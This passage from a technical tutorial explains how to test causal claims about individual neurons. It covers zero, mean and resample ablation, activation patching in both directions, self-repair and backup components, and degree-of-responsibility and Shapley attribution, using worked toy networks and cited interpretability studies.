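5. Sweep the activation through the values in between.
6. Repeat the replacements on pairs and larger groups of neurons.
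7. Do the same to random neurons that are about equally active.
8. Repeat the tests on inputs that played no part in choosing the neuron.
9. Report every neuron tested, including those that had no effect.

Scores make a good shortlist because they cover every neuron at once, although attribution patching sometimes ranks an important component too low.

### The claim and its contrast

In the running example, h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and f = 2·h_1 + h_2. Suppose the network accepts an input when f is above 5. It accepts (3, 1), where h_1 = 3, h_2 = 2 and f = 8, and rejects (1, 1), where h_1 = 1, h_2 = 0 and f = 2. The claim to test is that h_1 causes the network to accept (3, 1) but reject (1, 1).

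Without a contrast, it is unclear which activation h_1 should have had instead of 3. Recording both the decision and the output also helps. Setting h_2 to zero lowers the output from 8 to 6, but the network still accepts the input, so looking only at the decision would miss the effect. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, recommends a continuous measure that isn't near its lowest or highest possible value. A model that already gets almost every answer wrong can't do much worse, however important the deleted part is.

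### What to put in the neuron's place

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over many inputs, which removes only what is specific to the current input. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on another input, usually chosen at random. Single draws are noisy, so *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 alternative prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds a constant chosen to disturb the model's performance as little as possible.

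The table shows the first three applied to h_1 on the input (3, 1). The mean and the resampled values come from h_1's activations on four inputs: 3 on (3, 1), 2 on (3, 0), 2 on (2, 1) and 1 on (1, 1).

| Replacement | New value of h_1 | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | Reject |
| Mean | 2 | 6 | Accept |
| Resampled from (3, 0) or (2, 1) | 2 | 6 | Accept |
| Resampled from (1, 1) | 1 | 4 | Reject |

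Every replacement lowers the output, but only two change the decision. Someone who reports that "ablating h_1 flips the decision" therefore has to specify which ablation they used.

Zeroing a neuron can also put the network in a state that no input produces. If the inputs can't be negative, as with pixel brightness, x_1 − x_2 is never larger than x_1 + x_2, so h_2 never exceeds h_1 by more than 1. Setting h_1 to 0 while h_2 stays at 2 therefore creates an impossible state, whereas setting h_1 to 1 gives the activations that the input (2, 0) produces. In a deep network, the later layers weren't trained on impossible combinations and may respond erratically to them. Han and colleagues avoided zeros because the resulting drop in performance might have nothing to do with what the neurons normally do.

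Rushing and Nanda show one such side effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). Zeroing an attention head can raise the logit of the correct token even when the head itself was raising it. Removing the head's output reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains.

Realistic values reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple geometric setting, patching individual neurons often enough will produce unnatural states. Suppose that all natural states of two neurons lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. The states (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both natural, but patching the second neuron's activation from the second state into the first gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the origin.

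### Measuring the size of the change

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Let m be the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two inputs, and Δ its activation on the contrasting input minus that on the original. Replacing the activation with v then gives a dose of

λ = 2·(m − v)/Δ.

The original activation has a dose of 1, the contrasting activation has a dose of −1, and their midpoint has a dose of 0. For h_1, m is 2 and Δ is 1 − 3 = −2, so zero ablation has a dose of −2, which is twice as far from the midpoint as the contrasting activation. If a neuron's original and contrasting activations were 10 and 9, zero ablation would have a dose of −19, because it would change the activation by 10 when the two activations differ by only 1.

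With zero, mean or resample ablation, the dose depends on the data and can differ for every pair of inputs. Sweeping the activation lets the experimenter choose the dose. With h_2 at 2, raising h_1 from 1 to 3 raises the output steadily from 4 to 8, and the network starts to accept the input when h_1 passes 1.5. A gradual response over ordinary values is better evidence of the neuron's normal role than an effect that appears only at an extreme value. In the four language models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, responses were close to linear between doses of −1 and 1 and levelled off below −1.

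### Patching in both directions

Noising replaces an activation in the original run to test whether the answer depended on it. Denoising puts the original activation into the contrasting run to test whether the answer appears there.

| Neuron patched | (3, 1) with the activation from (1, 1) | (1, 1) with the activation from (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, accept | 2, reject |
| h_1 | 4, reject | 6, accept |
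| h_2 | 6, accept | 4, reject |

For this pair of inputs, the high activation of h_1 was necessary and sufficient for acceptance, and the activation of h_2 was neither, which supports the claim about h_1.

The two tests can give different results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, noising either one in the original run destroys the answer, but restoring only one in the contrasting run doesn't recover it. If either one is enough for C, restoring one recovers the answer, but noising one at a time identifies neither A nor B. Someone who doesn't know how the network combines its neurons should therefore run both tests.

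A successful denoising test can still mislead. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts a dispute over patches to combinations of neurons. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway that is dormant in normal runs. Wu and colleagues questioned how often this happens in practice.

### Why patching and ablation measure different things

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching a component and deleting it depend on different quantities. The theorem covers a network in which each component adds its activation times a weight to a total, and the sign of the total decides the answer. Suppose a neuron with weight w has an activation of a on the first input and b on the second. On the second input,

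patching in the first activation changes the total by w·(a − b),

zeroing the neuron changes the total by −w·b.

The effect of patching a neuron depends on the difference between its activations in the two runs, while the effect of zeroing it depends on its activation in the current run, so the size of one effect does not limit the size of the other.

For example, take two neurons with weights of 1. Both have an activation of 1 on the first input and −0.5 on the second, so the totals are 2 and −1. The network answers yes to the first input and no to the second. Patching either neuron's first activation into the second run raises the total to 0.5, which changes the answer to yes. Zeroing either neuron in the second run raises the total only to −0.5, so the answer is still no. Zeroing either one on the first input leaves a total of 1, so the answer is still yes. Each neuron therefore looks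 decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation. Both results are correct because patching either neuron is sufficient to change the second answer, but neither neuron is necessary for the first.

If a neuron is equally active on both inputs, like the constant one in the previous section, zeroing it changes the total but patching it doesn't.

The theorem assumes that the other components don't respond when one changes. Khemais tested this assumption on small transformers trained on an artificial task. The more the components interacted, the worse the simple sum predicted the altered network's behaviour, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations. But patching and ablation give different results in the example even though its components don't interact, so a gap between the two doesn't prove that the network compensated for the deletion.

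### Random neurons, new inputs and null results

A large effect from deleting a neuron is little evidence that the neuron is special if deleting any other neuron would have the same effect. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) examines models that judge from recorded speech whether a person is cognitively impaired. Deleting a chosen 0.5% of the neurons in the MLP layers shifted the log-odds of the judgement by 1.6 to 2.6 in the four strongest cases. Deleting random sets of the same size from the same layers shifted it by an average of at most 0.17.

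However, random neurons may be less active than the chosen ones, so deleting them would have less effect. The paper therefore compares its strongest sets with equally active neurons. In the running example, the unconnected neuron h_3 from the previous section would be a suitable control for h_1, because both have an activation of 3. The paper also tested a different decision and found that deleting the chosen neurons did not change the models' judgement of the speaker's gender.

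*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used similar controls for features tied to one token. Deleting these features did more damage than deleting random features with equally strong activations, even among the weakest quarter, so activation strength didn't explain the difference.

New inputs are necessary because the best of thousands of neurons will look good on the data used to select it. Huang therefore measured the effects of GPT-2's 144 attention heads on two separate sets of inputs. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.974, and the five heads chosen on the first set clearly outperformed 1,000 random selections on the second. The evidence that these heads mattered specifically for the task was weaker. Huang reported a p-value of 0.078 for the first run and 0.274 for a larger rerun planned in advance.

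In the same study, a naive way of zeroing heads and a corrected one, which acts before the layer's output projection mixes the heads together, had almost uncorrelated effects (0.057). Their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. An ablation can change the wrong values, so printing the activations before interpreting the result is a useful check.

A result may also fail to carry over to another model or to new data. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) deleted neurons linked to the agent of a sentence, the one performing the action. Performance fell by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small but by 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium, while deleting random neurons had almost no effect. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), the neuron that ranked highest in ablation tests worked well as a detector in four of five models but did no better than a random neuron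 in the fifth. The single-neuron detector also failed on new data, while a detector that used whole attention heads still worked.

Some neurons pass demanding causal tests. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer that fills in number puzzles, using boards where two cells each have only one possible digit. Mean-ablating the neuron or neurons associated with one of the cells lowered the logit of that cell's correct digit by an average of 11.4 over 1,000 new boards. The logit for the other cell on the same board rose by 0.66, so the ablation can't simply have damaged the model's ability to solve puzzles.

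If someone tests 1,000 neurons at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will appear to have an effect even if none does. Readers can judge a positive result only if they know how many neurons showed no effect in the same test.

| Result for neuron N | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The output changes but the answer doesn't | N contributed to the output but didn't decide the answer |
| Replacing N's activation changes the answer | The answer depended on N, for that replacement |
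| N's activation produces the answer in the contrasting run | N was sufficient, given the other activations in that run |
| The answer changes only when N and other neurons change together | N may be redundant with those neurons |
| Equally active random neurons do the same | The effect isn't specific to N |
| Nothing changes | N had no effect large enough to detect, alone or in the groups tested |

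Interpreting the fourth result requires one more run, which changes the other neurons but not N. If the answer changes in that run, N may have contributed nothing to the fourth result.

### Neurons that can replace each other

Even a clean intervention can give a misleading picture of who was responsible. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 and the output is

min(1, h_1 + h_2).

As with the redundant inputs earlier, both gradients are zero, and the output falls only if both neurons are deleted. Testing each neuron alone would therefore suggest that neither matters.

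Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that no score computed from single components in the intact network can reliably find such a backup. For example, suppose a third neuron, h_3, also has an activation of 1 but isn't connected to the output. In the intact network, h_2 and h_3 have the same activation, the same gradient of zero and the same ablation effect of zero, so any score based on these numbers is the same for both. But after h_1 is deleted, deleting h_2 lowers the output by 1, while deleting h_3 still has no effect.

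Their method therefore measures each candidate's ablation effect twice, once with a set of important components present and once with that set removed, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. This takes two runs per candidate on each input, plus two that all candidates share, so it is much faster than testing every group. However, the user must already know which components belong to that set.

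One test of the method used attention heads in GPT-2 Small, with prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads contribute heavily to predicting "Mary". Removing them changed the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone. The method separated the backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best score computed from the intact model reached 0.665. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the AUC was only about 0.40, so the method wasn't just finding heads that react to any disturbance.

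### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found compensation on a larger scale in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. When they replaced the output of one attention layer during factual questions, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Later MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

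Rushing and Nanda then studied individual heads on ordinary text. They compared what a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how far that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3. This self-repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it overshot and improved the prediction. They attributed perhaps 30% of it to the final normalisation and thought the rest was unlikely to have a single explanation.

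Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that seem to compensate for a deleted component were already active before the deletion, counteracting its effect. Suppose a neuron c has an activation of 10 and adds 10 to the output, and a later neuron subtracts 60% of c's activation from the output. The output is 10 − 6 = 4. Deleting c removes both contributions, so the output falls by 4 instead of 10. The network seems to have made up for a loss of 6, but the later neuron has only stopped subtracting 6.

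A sweep can distinguish this from a backup that starts to work only when c falls below, say, 3. If c drops to 5, the later neuron subtracts 3 instead of 6, while such a backup would still be inactive.

They ran such sweeps while four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, setting one or two neurons to the values they had on the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. Of 81 later neurons and similar units, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, with 52 opposing the first neurons and 16 passing their signal on. Lines fitted to the responses at three sizes of change predicted the responses at sizes in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

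This is the best current explanation of self-repair, but the evidence comes mainly from one task and from units chosen because their weights favour or suppress words about truth. It also fits poorly with the description of GPT-2's backup heads as dormant. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in that circuit and found that seven followed the linear pattern, but all seven were already opposing the main heads. The other three may work differently.

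Either way, it helps to delete a neuron twice, once letting the later layers respond and once holding them at their original activations. In the example with c, the output falls by 4 when the later layers respond, which is the overall effect of removing c. It falls by 10 when they are held fixed, which is the amount c itself added.

### Degree of responsibility

McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for an answer when another would have taken over, and they suggest looking to theories of actual causation, which deal with the causes of particular events. Under these theories, something can be a cause even if the event would have happened without it.

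Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn one such theory into a number. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different for this cause to become decisive. Something that isn't a cause gets 0. With min(1, h_1 + h_2), deleting h_2 makes h_1 decisive, so k is 1 and each neuron has a degree of 1/2. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one more could change the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

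A low degree can therefore mean that the system is robust, not that the part did little. If any one of three neurons alone can keep the output on, each has a degree of 1/3, and the output stays on when any two are turned off.

A dormant backup is a different case from two active neurons. Suppose a neuron p produces the output, and a backup b becomes active only if p fails. If we delete p and hold b at its actual activation of 0, the output disappears. No other change from what really happened is needed, so p has a degree of 1 and b has 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem using two children who throw rocks at a bottle. The first child's rock breaks it, and the second child's would have broken it a moment later. They add that if one rejects the idea of a perfectly aimed second rock missing, the second child would have to not throw, and the first child's degree falls to 1/2. Anyone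 who considers a frozen backup equally unrealistic should also give p a degree of 1/2.

Whether a neuron counts as a cause also depends on the definition of a cause. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses a 2015 version of the definition, which allows the other variables to be held only at their actual values. Under that version, neither neuron in min(1, h_1 + h_2) is a cause by itself, but the two together are. Further experiments on the network could not decide between the definitions, because the network's outputs are the same under both.

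### Shapley values for neurons

The Shapley value, applied earlier to input features, instead averages what each neuron adds to the output over every possible order of adding the neurons. Unlike degrees of responsibility, Shapley values always sum to the total being divided. For the votes in the table, they divide one victory among the people who voted for the winner.

| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
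|---|---|---|
| Each of two redundant neurons | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each voter in an 11–0 vote | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Each winning voter in a 6–5 vote | 1 | 1/6 |

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that the degree of responsibility depends only on the size of the smallest group a cause belongs to, not on how many such groups there are. Suppose the output stays on if neuron c is active, or if a and b are both active, and all three are active now. Switching the output off requires removing c and either a or b, so each neuron has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But c belongs to both of the smallest groups that can switch the output off, while a and b belong to one each. The Shapley value is accordingly 2/3 for c and 1/6 each for a and b. The degree of responsibility is better for measuring how close a neuron was to being decisive, and the Shapley value is better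 for dividing credit.

Shapley values and degrees of responsibility both take a lot of computing. An exact Shapley calculation needs the output for every subset of neurons. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) notes that even the 12 attention heads in one layer of GPT-2 have 4,096 subsets. To find a neuron's degree of responsibility among 1,000 others, one may have to try 1,000 single deletions, then 499,500 pairs, then about 166 million groups of three. The search can stop at the first group that makes the neuron decisive, and any such group of k neurons shows that the degree is at least 1/(1 + k).

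Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made the Shapley calculation feasible by sampling random orders. They skipped subsets so small that the network no longer worked, and stopped sampling neurons that were clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a network with 2,976 filters, this took fewer than 10,000 samples for most filters, compared with about 100,000 for plain sampling. They then scored 17,216 filters in the image classifier Inception-v3. Replacing the top 10 with their mean outputs cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and replacing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while replacing 20 random filters did not change its accuracy. These scores measure importance for accuracy over many images, so they don't show which filters caused any one decision. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same shortcuts because exact values still take too much computation.

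For a claim about a single answer, degrees of responsibility and Shapley values can be calculated exactly within a shortlist of neurons. Ten neurons have 1,024 subsets, so the calculation takes 1,024 runs of the network, one for each subset. Backups outside the shortlist stay active in every run, so the results can still understate what the ten neurons did.
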